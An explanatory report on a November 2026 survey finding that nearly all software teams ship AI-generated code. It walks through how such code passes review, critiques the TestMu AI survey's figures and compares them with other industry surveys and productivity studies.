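# The November 2026 finding that nearly all software teams ship AI-generated code

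## How AI-written code gets from a prompt to a live system

Cawley (2026) reported in November on a study in which nearly all software teams admitted to releasing AI-generated code. According to the study, verification (checking that code is safe and does what it should) "has not kept pace with that shift".

Software consists of source code, which is text in a programming language that a team keeps in a shared store called a repository. AI-generated code is code that an AI model wrote wholly or mostly. A developer who accepts half a line from a tool and one who receives forty finished files have both used AI, and surveys draw the line between them in different places. To ship code is to release it to production, the live system that users depend on. Most teams put code through a series of checks before shipping it, and most of those checks are older than the AI tools.

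To see where the checks happen, suppose a web shop wants to take 10% off any order of €100 or more, excluding gift cards.

### From the request to the code

The change starts as a request, often a ticket in a tracking system. List Apart's *Running Code Reviews with Confidence* recommends that every change, even a typo fix, begin with a description of why it is necessary and what the outcome should be. Misunderstandings are easiest to catch at this point. A colleague or an AI tool may ask whether the delivery charge counts towards the €100, or whether customers can combine the discount with a voucher, which only the people who run the shop can answer.

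The developer then turns the ticket into a prompt, which eu-LISA's *Generative AI in Software Development* defines as an instruction that a person gives to a generative AI model to produce an output. The next step depends on the kind of tool, and the kinds differ in how much of the code the developer sees while the tool writes it.

With code completion, the tool proposes the next few words or lines as the developer types, and she accepts or rejects each proposal. If the tool suggests "greater than 100" where the ticket requires "100 or more", she can see the wrong symbol as it enters the file.

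A chat assistant answers a question with a whole block of code. The developer copies it into the right file herself, so she at least has to find out where it belongs and what code surrounds it. She may read the block closely or hardly at all.

A coding agent carries out a programming task over many steps, editing files and running commands itself. It searches the repository for the code that calculates the shop's prices, changes it, adds a line to the checkout page and the confirmation email, writes and runs tests, and fixes whatever fails. The developer can watch, or come back later to a finished change to six files, several of which she has never opened. Many products offer all of these ways of working, and a developer may switch between them within an hour.

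Simple errors rarely get past this stage, whichever tool the developer uses. The code editor underlines a misspelled name, and the compiler, the program that translates source code into a form a computer can run, rejects code that breaks the rules of the language. An agent receives the same error messages and revises the code until they stop. Trent (2026), in *AI-Generated Code Is Still Insecure (and Getting Faster)*, considers this part of the problem essentially solved, since models now produce code that compiles nearly every time, but he does not think the same of security.

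### The pull request

So far the new rule exists only on a branch, a separate line of work that leaves the shop's main code untouched. To add it to the main code, the developer or the agent opens a pull request, which submits the proposed changes for checking first. *About pull requests*, from GitHub, the largest code-hosting site, describes the usual sequence as creating a branch, saving changes to it, opening the request, discussing and revising the changes, and merging them into the main code.

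According to GitHub's *Pull requests*, a pull request gives reviewers one place to find a description, the branch's history, automated test results, any alerts from code scanners, and the "diff", a line-by-line display of what the change adds and removes. An author can also mark the request as a draft, which blocks the merge until she marks it ready.

The author of a change is the first person who can catch a problem in it. Google engineers, in a published account of their process, report that expecting a review makes people more careful. They reread the change before sending it and finish tests they had planned to leave for later. When an agent opens its own pull request, no person makes these checks before review unless the team restores that step, for instance by allowing agents to open only drafts.

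### Automated checks

Opening the request normally starts automated checks, tests and scans, which usually run before the merge. A unit test runs one piece of code by itself. For the discount, sensible unit tests would try baskets of €99.99, €100 and €100.01, and one containing only gift cards. An integration test runs several parts of the system together, such as a complete checkout with a voucher, a delivery charge and tax. Older tests also run again to check whether the new rule has broken something that used to work.

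Scanners examine code without running it. *Guidelines on Minimum Standards for Developer Verification of Software* (Black, Guttman and Okun, 2021), from the US standards institute NIST, recommends them for finding problems that running the program is unlikely to reveal, such as a password left in the code. Scanners have difficulty finding faults in access control, and nearly all of them raise some false alarms.

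Google's *Continuous Integration* explains that teams have to decide which tests to run before the merge, which to run after it, and which to save for staging, a copy of the live system used for testing. Quick tests tend to go first because a developer is waiting for the results.

These checks run automatically, but somebody had to decide what they should look for. If an agent wrote both the discount rule and its tests, and wrongly assumed that the €100 included delivery, the tests contain the same mistake as the rule and will pass. Two developers writing for the technology publisher O'Reilly also warn that AI-generated code is more likely than human code to pass its unit tests and then fail integration tests, because each piece works on its own but breaks an assumption that other code depends on. This is their judgment as practitioners, and the article does not directly compare the two kinds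 of code. In the shop, the invoice program might assume that the prices of the items add up to the total. A discount that lowers only the total would pass its own tests but produce invoices that do not add up.

### Code review and the merge

In code review, a person or AI tool other than the author reads and approves a pull request. In most teams the reviewer has been a colleague, though AI tools now do some of the reviewing. The reviewer reads the diff, comments on particular lines, and waits for answers or a new version. This can repeat several times.

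Companies differ in what an approval certifies. At Google, every change needs three approvals. Another engineer must confirm that the code does what its author claims and that other people can understand it. An owner of that part of the code must agree that the change belongs there, and someone trained in the programming language must confirm that it follows the company's conventions. One person can often give all three, and an author who owns the code and has the training needs only the first. Google's engineers value review more for keeping code understandable over the years than for finding bugs, which matters when a team proposes to replace reviewers with better bug-finders.

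A reviewer of the discount rule could notice problems that no test covers. For example, the agent may have built a second promotions module when the shop already had one, or last year's summer sale may still be in the code and will now stack with the new discount. To notice these problems, the reviewer has to know the system well. *Modern Code Review* describes the job as holding in mind the existing system, the proposed change and the ideal solution at once, which is hard to do when tired.

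Merging a pull request adds its changes to the shared code. The hosting site can disable the merge button until the request meets certain conditions. Microsoft's *What are pull requests?* lists at least one approving review and a pass in all required checks as common ones. If a colleague changed the tax calculation while the discount was waiting for review, GitHub can often prepare a trial version of the merged code, so that the automated checks run on both changes together and can catch problems caused by combining them. The site can check that someone clicked "approve", but not whether that person understood the code.

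### Release

Some teams release every merge within minutes, while others collect a week's changes and release them together after a trial on the staging system. Many hide a new feature behind a flag, a switch that turns it on for chosen users without another release. The O'Reilly article recommends accepting that some faults will get through, turning the change on for 1% of users, watching the measurements, and quickly rolling back to the previous version if something looks wrong.

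Once the code is live, monitoring software, the engineers on duty, customers and sometimes the accounts department catch the remaining faults. Suppose the gift-card exception works on the shop's website but not in its phone app, which nobody tested. Customers discover that they can buy €100 of credit for €90, and gift-card sales jump. This is an escaped defect, a fault that passes every check and is found only in production. Teams often track these faults through their change failure rate, the share of releases that cause a fault needing a fix or a rollback. If the shop makes fifty releases in a month and has to repair or withdraw four of them, its rate is 8%. The rate includes only faults that somebody notices, so a one-cent rounding error in the customer's favor could stay in the code for years without being counted.

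### What an author knows

An agent's pull request can pass through this sequence in the same way as a person's, because no step requires a human author. But the customs of code review developed around authors who could answer for their work. At Google, for example, reviewers should defer to the author's approach unless an alternative would make the code easier to understand or work better. This custom is reasonable when the author has thought about the options, but much less so when the person named on the request never considered any.

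A developer who wrote the discount rule by hand usually knows why each line is there. If a reviewer asks why the code rounds the discount down to the nearest cent, she can say that the accounts department insisted on it or admit that she never thought about it, and either answer helps the reviewer. A developer who asked an agent to write the rule may not know whether there was a reason. She can ask the agent, and its explanation may well be correct, but someone then has to check the explanation as well as the code.

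Human-written code can also be hard to explain. Developers have always copied fragments from websites, forgotten their own reasoning and left for other jobs, and every team builds on libraries, which are ready-made code written by outsiders. With code written by AI agents, the reason for a line may already be missing when the code is reviewed, rather than three years later when the author has left.

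Aitel and Geer (2025) argued in *AI and Secure Code Generation* that once AI systems set their own objectives and rewrite their own code, people will lose track of why the code exists. Their more modest point, that the standard frameworks for secure development assume predictable human coders and clear accountability, already applies to ordinary teams. LeadDev's *AI-generated code sparks production confidence crisis* (2026) describes these assumptions failing, with developers merging code they cannot explain and nobody sure who is responsible when the live system breaks.

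A person can rebuild the missing knowledge by reading, and the O'Reilly article suggests that an engineer who cannot write a test for the code probably does not understand it well enough to ship it. Reading and testing take time, and agents produce code quickly. AAIF's *Code is cheap, proof is the bottleneck* describes a system at the company A Place for Mom that agents built from the start. Its team produced 3,478 pull requests in ten months, more than eleven a day, and merged 2,822 of them. A ten-stage pipeline of AI reviewers helped the team keep up. When checking falls behind, teams build up what Werner Vogels, the chief technology officer of Amazon's cloud business, has called "verification debt". The code-checking company Sonar also uses the phrase, according to ITPro.

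### What verification covers

People often call all of this "testing", but verification is wider. Black and colleagues include code review and scanning as well as running the program, but they exclude failures that users report after release. That boundary is hard to apply to a team that releases to 1% of its users to see what breaks, and in the broad sense verification also includes monitoring. Under any definition, it needs something to check against, such as a specification, a coding standard or a list of known weaknesses. If the shop never decided whether delivery counts towards the €100, no test or review can establish which behavior is correct.

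It helps to keep apart what a team may be asking when it checks code:

- **Does it run?** The discount code compiles, and the checkout does not crash. Machines answer this well for the cases they try, although no team can try every possible input.
- **Does it do what the team wanted?** An order of exactly €100 gets the discount and a gift card does not. Tests can settle such points once someone has written down the intention, and people have to supply the intention.
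- **Is it secure?** Suppose the customer's browser works out the discount and the shop's server accepts the result. Every honest customer pays the right price, and a dishonest one can edit the figure and pay a euro.

The last case would pass any test that imitates an ordinary purchase, so good answers to the other questions are little evidence of security. Flaws also differ in urgency. Aitel and Geer distinguish a hazard, which is a weakness in the code, from a risk, which is a weakness an attacker can reach and exploit. The same careless calculation would be a hazard but not much of a risk in a tool that only two trusted employees can open.

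These distinctions matter when reading surveys, because a team that runs its unit tests on every change and a team that also hires people to attack its checkout can both truthfully say they verify AI-generated code. It also matters who runs the survey, since much of the evidence in this field comes from vendor surveys, which a company runs or pays for while selling a related product. InfoQ's *Survey Finds AI-Generated Code Increases Debugging and Failure Rates* (2026) covers a typical one, which found that coding agents had moved the main bottleneck to debugging, understanding and maintaining code. Undo, the company that commissioned the survey, sells tools for tracing the causes of faults.

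## What the November 2026 study found

The study that Cawley reported on 21 November was probably *State of AI in Quality Engineering 2026*, a survey by TestMu AI, which sells software-testing tools. The company announced the survey eight days earlier in a press release, *81% of Software Teams Have Merged AI-Written Code They Didn't Fully Understand* (2026). Cawley's headline does not name the company, so the link is an inference from the timing and subject.

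The wording also matches, though this is weaker evidence. On 16 November *manage it*, a German magazine for IT managers, covered TestMu AI's survey in *81 Prozent liefern Code aus, den sie nicht verstehen* ("81 percent ship code they do not understand"). Much like Cawley's headline, the article describes independent control of AI's work as failing to keep pace. But the complaint is common in the industry. Sauce Labs' *The Enterprise AI Code Verification Crisis* (2026), a July survey by another seller of testing tools, concluded that code verification "hasn't caught up". If the inference is wrong, Cawley's "nearly all" comes from another survey, but the results below are still TestMu AI's.

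The main results are:

- 81% of teams have merged AI-written code or tests that they did not fully understand. Among developers the figure is 93%.
- At 40% of teams, AI writes more than half of the production code.
- 44% of teams see more defects reach production.
- 41% of teams run automated checks on AI-written code before merging it.
- 97% of teams use AI in testing or plan to.

The 81% comes from TestMu AI's headline, and the 40%, 44% and 41% come from the subheading of the release's Chinese version (TestMu AI, 2026). The figures for developers and for AI in testing come from the summary by *manage it*. None of these sources gives the number of respondents, their countries, the survey dates, the recruitment method or the wording of the questions. Several of the results could mean quite different things depending on these details, so anyone relying on the figures should look for them in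 the full report.

### The figure behind "nearly all"

None of these results measures the share of teams that ship AI-generated code. The 97% figure is the closest to "nearly all", but it covers teams that use AI in testing or plan to, so it could include teams that have never shipped AI-generated code.

The survey question behind the 40% result seems a more likely source of the headline figure, though this is a guess. To get that result, TestMu AI must have asked how much of a team's production code AI writes, and the answers would also show how many teams put the share above zero.

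Whatever the exact figure, a team needs very little AI-generated code to count as shipping it. If every team in an industry went from 1% AI-generated code to 90%, the share of teams shipping it would stay at 100%. The finding supports the claim that AI-generated code is now ordinary, but it is little help in estimating how much of it there is or how much risk it brings. Sauce Labs set a higher threshold and found that 83% of organizations run production code that is more than 10% AI-generated.

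The choice of respondents can also produce a figure close to 100%. Sonar's *State of Code Developer Survey report* (2026) covers only adults in technology jobs who write code or manage developers and who had used AI at work within the past year. This group is reasonable for learning how people use the tools, but it cannot show how many people use them, because Sonar excluded everyone who does not. If TestMu AI screened its respondents similarly, the screening would largely explain the "nearly all" finding.

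### Merging code without fully understanding it

The headlines state the 81% result more strongly than the summary in the magazine *manage it*, which says that teams had merged AI code or AI tests they did not fully understand. TestMu AI's headline leaves out the tests. The magazine's headline changes "have merged" to "ship" and drops "fully".

Tests normally stay in the repository and never run on the live system, so a team that once accepted a puzzling AI-written test would count towards the 81% even if it understood every line of its product. The word "fully" also makes the standard demanding. In the web shop, a developer may know exactly what the discount rule does but be unsure why the agent chose a particular rounding function, and could honestly answer yes for that reason.

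Because "have merged" covers a team's whole history, the 81% figure doesn't measure how often teams merge AI-written code they don't understand. A team that understands 98% of the AI-written changes it merges would still have about an 80% chance of being counted after 80 merges (1 − 0.98^80), assuming each merge is independent.

The same formula shows how many different situations fit the result:

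| Share of merges not fully understood | Merges needed for an 81% chance of at least one |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | about 1,660 |
| 0.5% | about 330 |
| 2% | about 82 |
| 10% | about 16 |
| 50% | 2 or 3 |

Busy teams reach these numbers quickly. The team at A Place for Mom merged 2,822 changes in ten months. If it had a one-in-a-thousand chance of not understanding each change, the chance that it merged at least one it didn't understand would be about 94%. The formula is only a rough guide, because teams differ in how often they merge changes they don't understand, and difficult changes tend to cluster. It doesn't make the result reassuring either, because 81% is equally compatible with teams that understand half of what they merge.

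The higher figure for developers may have a similar explanation. If every merge carries the same 2% chance of including a change that a participant doesn't fully understand, someone who has taken part in 82 merges has an 81% chance of having met at least one such change, and after 132 merges the chance is 93%. Developers probably handle more merges than testers or managers, so they could report more of these cases without being any less careful.

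The separate figure for developers also suggests that TestMu AI surveyed people in several kinds of job, and that "81% of teams" means 81% of the people who answered. The total would then depend on the mix of jobs, and a survey of the same industry with more developers would have produced a higher figure. If developers made up half of the sample, 69% of the other respondents must have answered yes. If developers made up a third, 75% of the others must have done so.

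Without the same question about human-written code, we can't tell from the 81% how much of the problem is new. Developers also merge colleagues' changes that they only partly understand, and did so long before AI tools existed. It would be more useful to ask about a fixed span of recent work, for example how many of the team's last twenty AI-written merges nobody on the team could have explained.

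### More than half of production code

The 40% result gives a better idea of quantity than "nearly all" does, because it sets a threshold that many teams don't reach. Even so, if 40% of teams are above half and the other 60% are between zero and half, the average share of AI-written code across teams could be anywhere from 20% to 70%. The share of all code could differ from that average if large teams use AI more or less than small ones.

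"Production code" might mean everything running on the live system, or only what the team has added recently. Suppose the web shop has 500,000 lines written by hand and adds 100,000 lines a year. Even if AI wrote every new line, it would take five years for AI-written code to make up half of the total. Few established teams have used coding agents for that long, so the respondents who answered "more than half" were probably thinking of recent work, work on young products, or overestimated.

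It is also hard to decide which code AI "wrote", because a developer may have rewritten half of an agent's function, or an agent may have tidied up one a developer wrote. Sonar partly avoided this problem by asking about code that was "AI-assisted or generated", a wider category that will produce higher shares. Few teams record the origin of each line, so most answers are estimates from memory.

### Automated checks before the merge

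Taken literally, the 41% figure is the most alarming of the set, because it would mean that 59% of teams merge AI-written code into the shared codebase without any test or scan. That would be surprising, since opening a pull request normally starts such checks regardless of who wrote the change.

The wording could account for much of the gap. A team that runs its usual tests on every pull request checks AI-written code automatically, so one respondent from that team might answer yes. Another might think the question is about special checks for AI-written code and answer no. Some of the 59% may run their automated checks after the merge. The summary by *manage it* lists the figure under the heading "checking comes too late", which fits that explanation. Others may run automated checks on only some of their changes, or rely on human reviewers.

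A yes is also weak evidence of quality, since a team with only a formatting check would count toward the 41%. The figure would be far more informative if respondents had said which checks must pass before a merge.

Testing is a form of control, and nearly all of these teams use AI for it or plan to. This complicates the interpretation in manage it, which presents the 97% result as a sign that AI has become standard while control has not. The two results can both be true if, for instance, many teams use AI to draft tests but do not require those tests to pass before merging.

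### More defects in production

The 44% result measures a change in defects, so its meaning depends on the baseline. TestMu AI may have asked respondents to compare this year with last year, or the time since they adopted AI with the time before. Some teams will see more defects in any year, with or without AI, so it would help to know how many of the other 56% saw fewer, saw no change or did not know. If 40% of all respondents saw fewer, the increases and decreases would nearly balance, but if only 5% did, the result would show a serious deterioration.

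Defects can also increase while code improves. Suppose the web shop used to make fifty releases a month, four of which needed a repair. With AI tools it makes a hundred, and six need one. Its staff will correctly report more defects in production, even though the change failure rate has fallen from 8% to 6%. The increase still matters because customers encounter more faults, but the remedy may differ from the one for worsening code.

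The percentages do not establish that teams see more defects because AI writes most of their code and nobody checks it. The 40% with mostly AI-written code and the 44% with more defects add up to less than 100%, so the two groups might not overlap at all. Every team in the 41% that runs automated checks could also be among the 44% that see more defects. To test this explanation, TestMu AI would have to compare the defect answers of teams with and without checks, and even then the teams might differ in other ways.

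If the same people answered both questions, at least 22% of them run automated checks before merging but have still merged code they did not fully understand, because the two groups (81% and 41%) add up to 122%.

### Sample size and recruitment

The number of respondents probably matters less than how TestMu AI found them. Sauce Labs questioned 400 US executives and engineering leaders, and Sonar collected 1,149 responses from around the world. A result of 41% would have a margin of error of about five percentage points in a random sample of 400, and about three in a sample of 1,149. Even a sample of 100, with a margin of about ten points, would not change the overall pattern.

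Those margins apply only if every software team had an equal chance of being asked, which is rarely true of vendor surveys. A company can easily reach its own customers, newsletter readers and event attendees. TestMu AI's three-day online conference in August, on the shift to autonomous software development, drew more than 75,000 registrations, according to the company's *TestMu Conference 2026* (2026). If the company recruited from that list, its respondents would be unusually interested in both AI and testing, and the 97% in particular would be too high for the industry as a whole. If it paid an outside firm to find respondents, this problem would be smaller.

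The respondents' jobs affect what they can know. A developer knows which changes she struggled to follow. An executive may have only a general impression of these, but probably knows more about how many faults reached customers last quarter.

### The company's interest in the results

TestMu AI, formerly called LambdaTest, describes itself as an "Agentic AI Quality Engineering platform", meaning that AI agents do part of the work of planning, building and running checks on software. The company therefore has reasons to present AI-generated code as widespread and inadequately checked, and all five results suit it. High adoption suggests a large market, poor understanding and rising defects suggest a need, and the 41% figure suggests that most teams have yet to buy what they need. The 97% figure may also sway hesitant buyers by suggesting that nearly all other teams already ship AI-generated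 code.

The results may still be accurate, and a company that works with testers every day may know which questions to ask. The true figure could even be higher than 81%, because people dislike admitting that they approved work they did not understand.

The company's interest could most easily bias the results that depend on question wording. "Fully understand" and "automated checks" can both be read strictly or loosely, and a small change in either question could change its result by a large amount. The defect result could be biased in the same way if the question mentioned AI before asking whether defects had increased. The company also chose to lead with the most embarrassing number rather than the 40%. The share of AI-written production code depends less on question wording, but it is still an estimate, and a sample of AI enthusiasts would push it upwards.

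The magazine *manage it* concludes from the survey that IT managers should worry less about whether to use AI and more about who reliably verifies its work. It points out that AI now writes code, creates tests and even judges its own results. That concern is sound whatever the true percentages are, but the need for independent checking does not by itself favor any product. A team outside the 41% could start by requiring its existing tests to pass before every merge.

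## How the finding compares with other evidence

The November finding is that nearly all software teams ship AI-generated code and that their checking has fallen behind. Either claim could be true without the other, and evidence from elsewhere supports the first much more clearly than the second.

Six company surveys published in 2026 cover similar ground. Sonar surveyed developers who already used AI. SmartBear's *Closing the AI Software Quality Gap* covers people responsible for testing and quality, while Tricentis' *2026 Quality Transformation Report* (2026) also includes senior managers and some investors. Sembi surveyed quality and security staff. SmartBear, Tricentis and Sembi all sell testing tools. Black Duck, which sells security testing, surveyed engineers and their managers at larger companies. GitLab's *Organizations Are Generating AI Code Faster Than They Can Control It* (2026)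 reports a poll of developers and technology buyers. GitLab sells a platform for storing, checking and releasing code.

| Sponsor | Date | Sample | Question and result on AI use | Question and result on checking or control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonar | October 2025 | 1,149 AI users who write code or manage developers | What share of your committed code is AI-generated or significantly AI-assisted? Average: 42% | Do you always check such code before committing it? Completely agree: 48% |
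| SmartBear | January 2026 | 273 decision-makers in testing and quality | Have you adopted AI coding tools? Yes: 93% | Have you had quality problems because development outpaced testing? Yes: 60% |
| Black Duck | March 2026 | 831 engineers, operations staff and managers at companies with at least 500 employees | Do you use AI coding assistants? Yes: 97% | How does your organization control these assistants? "Fully governed": 30% |
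| Tricentis | April 2026 | 2,501 managers, investors and testing or operations staff in six countries | Is AI part of some or all of your software delivery? Yes: 68% | Do you ship untested code? Regularly: 60% |
| GitLab | Published June 2026 | 1,528 developers and technology buyers in six countries | – | Did you adopt AI tools faster than policies to govern them? Yes: 80% |
| Sembi | By May 2026 | Nearly 4,000 quality and security professionals | What share of your code is AI-generated or AI-assisted? 53% | Has AI-generated code increased demand on testing staff? Significantly: 61% |

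### Nearly everyone uses AI to write code

Black Duck's 97% and SmartBear's 93% are close to the November finding of "nearly all". *93% of Developers Use AI Coding Tools. Productivity Hasn't Moved*, an article updated in October 2026, lists similar results from JetBrains, a maker of programming tools (93%), and DORA, Google's research program on software delivery (90%). The *AI-assisted engineering Q4 impact report* from DX, which sells software that measures engineering teams' work, found that more than 90% of developers used AI at least monthly. Its data covered over 135,000 developers at 425 organizations and combined their answers with records from company systems, so it relied less on self-reporting.

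The 68% from Tricentis is the outlier, and the sample probably explains much of the gap. Nearly four-fifths of the respondents to the SmartBear and Black Duck surveys work at technology companies, whereas Tricentis recruited from manufacturing, energy, retail, finance and the public sector. Tricentis also asked what organizations had put in place, and developers sometimes use AI tools before their organization has adopted them. Sonar found that 35% of developers used their AI tools through personal accounts rather than employer-approved ones.

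Sonar came closer to measuring whether teams ship AI-generated code, rather than just use AI tools, by asking which kinds of work at the respondent's team or company involved AI. Prototypes came first at 88%, followed by production software for non-critical internal work (83%), production software for customers (73%) and business-critical software (58%). So at least 83% of these AI users worked somewhere that used AI on production code a year before the November study. "Nearly all" is believable for late 2026, although teams were less likely to use AI where a fault would do the most harm.

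### How much of the code AI writes

Sonar's respondents estimated that AI had generated or significantly assisted 42% of the code they committed in 2025. Committing code saves a set of changes to the repository's history, usually on a branch and before any pull request. DX's figure was 22% in the last quarter of that year.

Both figures can be right, because DX counts only AI-generated code that the team merged without major human rewriting, a narrower category than Sonar's. Both figures come from developers' own estimates. In DX's data, daily AI users put the share at 24% and monthly users at just over 20%. That difference is surprisingly small if people were describing only their own code, so some were probably guessing their team's average.

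DX's figure has since risen steeply, to 52.7% for the second quarter of 2026, from 34% in the first quarter and 24% in the last quarter of 2025, according to its *State of AI Impact in Engineering* (2026), published in July. But DX had earlier published lower figures for two of those quarters, 22% for the last quarter of 2025 and, in its *AI-assisted engineering Q1 impact report*, 27.4% for the first quarter of 2026, so it must have changed its method, its sample or both. Reock (2026), in *AI-generated merged code holds steady at ~30%*, explained that DX was then asking developers directly, whereas the July report lists the share under "AI-specific telemetry", which is data that tools record automatically. A change of method could account for part of the jump, so the share probably rose quickly, but by an uncertain amount. DX also acknowledges that its sample leans toward companies that pay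 to measure their developers' productivity.

*Who is using AI to code?* (2025) estimates AI use from code instead of surveying developers. The study trained a classifier, a program that learns to sort examples into categories, to recognize code written with substantial AI help. It then ran the classifier on more than 30 million commits to open-source Python projects on GitHub. According to the article that lists the JetBrains and DORA figures, the study estimated that roughly 30% of Python functions from contributors in the United States were written with such help in late 2024. A classifier makes mistakes, and heavily edited AI code can look human-written. The estimate also covers only Python and predates the wide use of coding agents. But it came from outside the companies that sell checking tools, and it shows that AI-generated code was already common two years before the November study.

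Some AI coding tools label the commits they help write, and counting these gives a firm lower limit on the share of commits that are AI-assisted. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) found that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had signed or authored more than 5% of all commits to public GitHub repositories by early 2026. The true share must be higher, because this figure covers only one product and misses developers who commit its code under their own names.

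The claim that AI generated or assisted 41% of all code in 2025 circulates more widely than any of these figures. It appears in the *2026 AI Code Generation Research Report* from Exceeds AI, a company that sells analytics for AI-written code. *93% of Developers Use AI Coding Tools. Productivity Hasn't Moved* traces the claim to Emad Mostaque, the founder of the image-generation company Stability AI. Mostaque took a GitHub figure for the share of code that users of its Copilot assistant had accepted from the tool, and applied it to all code.

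The claim extends a figure for Copilot users to everyone, which is a large step. If those users had written a fifth of the world's code and nobody else had used AI, 41% of their output would have been about 8% of the total. Accepting a suggestion also does not mean keeping it, since a developer may soon delete or rewrite it. DX's later figure of 52.7% does not support the claim, because it describes DX's customers in 2026 and uses another definition. TestMu AI's 41% is unrelated to the claim because it concerns automated checks.

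### What the surveys asked about checking

The share of people in Sonar's survey who say they check AI code could be reported as 48%, 75% or 95%, depending on the threshold. Sonar asked 1,149 people how far they agreed that they always check AI-generated or AI-assisted code before committing it. The 48% are those who completely agreed. Another 27% somewhat agreed, which probably means they usually check. Only 14% disagreed. In the same survey, 95% said they put at least some effort into reviewing, testing and correcting AI output.

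The alarming headline of ITPro's *So much for 'trust but verify'* says that nearly half of developers "don't check AI-generated code", but this counts every developer who expressed less than complete agreement as someone who never checks.

When the check happens also matters. A developer who commits unread code may still expect automated checks and a colleague to examine it. ITPro mentions an earlier survey by the software company Cloudsmith in which 67% of developers said they actively review code before deployment, by which time more people have had a chance to look at it. Sonar found that 57% used code scanners, also called static analysis tools, on AI-generated code, and another 13% used them only on code that developers had written. The 57% is higher than TestMu AI's 41%, even though static analysis is only one kind of automated check. This is probably because the questions were worded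 differently, as TestMu AI asked specifically about checks before the merge.

Tricentis asked about untested code of any origin. A company that skips tests on an old, hand-written billing program counts towards the 60%, and so might one that tests almost everything but regularly lets small changes through. In the full report, 30% of respondents blamed "having too much code to test". In the press release, Tricentis' *60% of Global Organizations are Shipping Untested Code* (2026), the same 30% blamed the volume of AI-generated code. ITPro's *Enterprises are shipping huge volumes of untested AI-generated code* (2026) later described the untested code itself as AI-generated.

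The Tricentis trend fits poorly with the claim that checking has fallen behind. The share shipping untested code was 63% in 2025 and 60% in 2026, while the amount of AI-generated code rose sharply. The small fall is not good evidence of improvement, because a different mix of countries could explain all of it. Tricentis (2025) surveyed 2,750 people in ten countries, the 2026 survey covered 2,501 in six, and the 2026 results ranged from 49% in the United Kingdom to 68% in Germany. Still, there is no sign of a rise. Shipping untested code was already common before AI wrote half of any team's software. The amount of untested code in each release could have grown, but a yes-or-no question cannot measure that.

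Black Duck and GitLab asked how organizations control AI tools, which is less directly related to whether they check the code. In Black Duck's survey, "fully governed" means that an organization formally approves AI assistants, manages them centrally and actively monitors them. Another 44% had approval policies but limited monitoring, 20% had informal guidelines and 6% let developers choose for themselves. The web shop could fall into the last group and still have a colleague review every pull request, or it could have a detailed policy on permitted tools and merge whatever they produce. GitLab's 80% figure indicates that policies came later than tools, which is normal for a new technology, but not whether the policies have since caught up.

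Answers about strain are more direct evidence of a lag. When Black Duck asked what slowed AI-generated code down, 52% named manual review and 51% security testing. Sembi's testing teams reported more demand. Among Sonar's respondents, 38% said that AI-generated code took more effort to review than a colleague's code, while 27% said it took less. All of these answers describe checks that teams do perform and that take time.

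SmartBear asked whether organizations had suffered quality problems because development moved faster than testing, and 60% said yes. One bad week in a year would be enough for a yes, and a testing department could have given the same answer before AI. SmartBear also asked experts how concerned they were that quality was suffering. It reports that 70% see "degraded application quality", but that figure measures concern and includes the moderately concerned.

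### Who answered, and the margin of error

Executives tend to think better of AI-generated code than technical staff do. In Black Duck's survey, 48% of top executives rated its quality as excellent, compared with 8% of technical staff. Tricentis found a similar split over testing. It reported that 93% of chief executives and technology chiefs believed their testing covered the most critical risks, compared with 70% of testing and operations staff.

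Executives and senior leaders made up 52% of Black Duck's sample, and technical staff only 13%, or about 108 people. Two-thirds of SmartBear's respondents were directors or above. In Sonar's sample, 85% wrote code themselves, so its survey is the best of the six on what individual developers do before they commit. The surveys with many executives may understate the problems, because executives are further from the work. SmartBear's could also overstate them, because a quarter of its respondents were directors of testing or quality, who stand to gain from a larger testing budget.

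The margin of error does not settle such doubts. For Sonar's 48%, the usual margin is 1.96 × √(0.48 × 0.52 ÷ 1,149), or about 2.9 percentage points, which would put the true share between 45% and 51% if the sample were random.

The formula does not account for uneven recruitment, which can matter far more. Suppose that developers who always check their code were one and a half times as likely as the rest to answer a survey from a code-checking company. A true share of 38% would then show up as 48%. If the less careful developers were instead one and a half times as likely to answer, a true share of 58% would also show up as 48%. The calculated margin would be three points in both cases, and a bigger sample would shrink it without correcting the error. The formula does not account for question wording either. Counting those who "somewhat agree" changes Sonar's result by 27 points, nine times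 the margin.

### Code written and code released

Records of what developers produced avoid many of these problems. Demirer and fellow economists followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, combining public records of their work with confidential Microsoft data on Copilot use. They compared code completion, coding agents that a developer supervises in real time, and agents that work alone and submit a pull request.

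People often pick up a new tool as they start a busy project, so simply comparing their output before and after adoption would mislead. The economists matched each adopter with a developer who had similar activity and had opened a pull request on the same date one year earlier. Using the previous year also excluded developers who were already using AI without leaving a public trace. The economists measured each adopter's weekly output against that adopter's average before adoption, then compared the change with the matched developer's. The results below are for weeks 21 to 30, after the first burst of experimentation had died down.

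| Weekly output | Code completion | Supervised agents |
|---|---|---|
| Lines changed | +228% | +741% |
| Files changed | +51% | +187% |
| Commits | +36% | +109% |
| Pull requests | +11% | +65% |
| Repositories worked on | +14% | +26% |
| Releases | +10% | +20% |

For developers using all three kinds of tool, the combined estimate is about 17 times as many lines and 30% more releases.

To test whether busy periods explained the gains, the economists ran the same comparison on Docker, a non-AI tool for packaging software. Its adopters made 23% more commits in the long run, compared with 109% for supervised agents. The timing of adoption may explain some of the AI effect, but probably not most of it.

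The 741% figure is an average of individual developers' percentage increases, not the growth in total code. If one developer goes from one commit a week to two and another from 100 to 110, their average gain is 55%, but together they produce only 11% more. The least active quarter of developers did gain the most from supervised agents, with 217% more commits, compared with 62% for the most active quarter. Agents also tend to write longer code than people, which increases the number of lines without adding anything useful. Commits and pull requests are better measures of work, and they still grew several times faster than releases.

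The release figure also has weaknesses. On GitHub, a release is a packaged version of a project with a version number and a list of changes. A web shop that updates its live site ten times a day may never create one. The estimate also excludes everyone who had published no release in the weeks before adoption, which is most of the sample. Claude Code users published 29% more releases, while the estimates for GitHub's supervised agent and OpenAI's Codex were close to zero.

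Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinking gains with a model in which each stage combines the output of the stage before it with human effort, such as review and coordination. If the earlier stage produces A times as much and the human effort stays the same, the next stage produces

(0.75 × A⁻³ + 0.25)^(−1/3)

times as much. The economists chose the numbers in the formula to fit the results for code completion. The exponents correspond to an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, which means that extra code is a poor replacement for human effort. Code completion multiplied lines by 3.28, and the formula turns this into a gain of 54% in files, close to the measured 51%. After four more stages the predicted gain in releases is 9%, and the measured one was 10%. As A grows without limit, the result approaches 1.59, so even an endless supply of code would raise the next stage by no more than 59%.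 Supervised agents did better than the formula predicts at the middle stages, presumably because they also help people prepare commits and pull requests.

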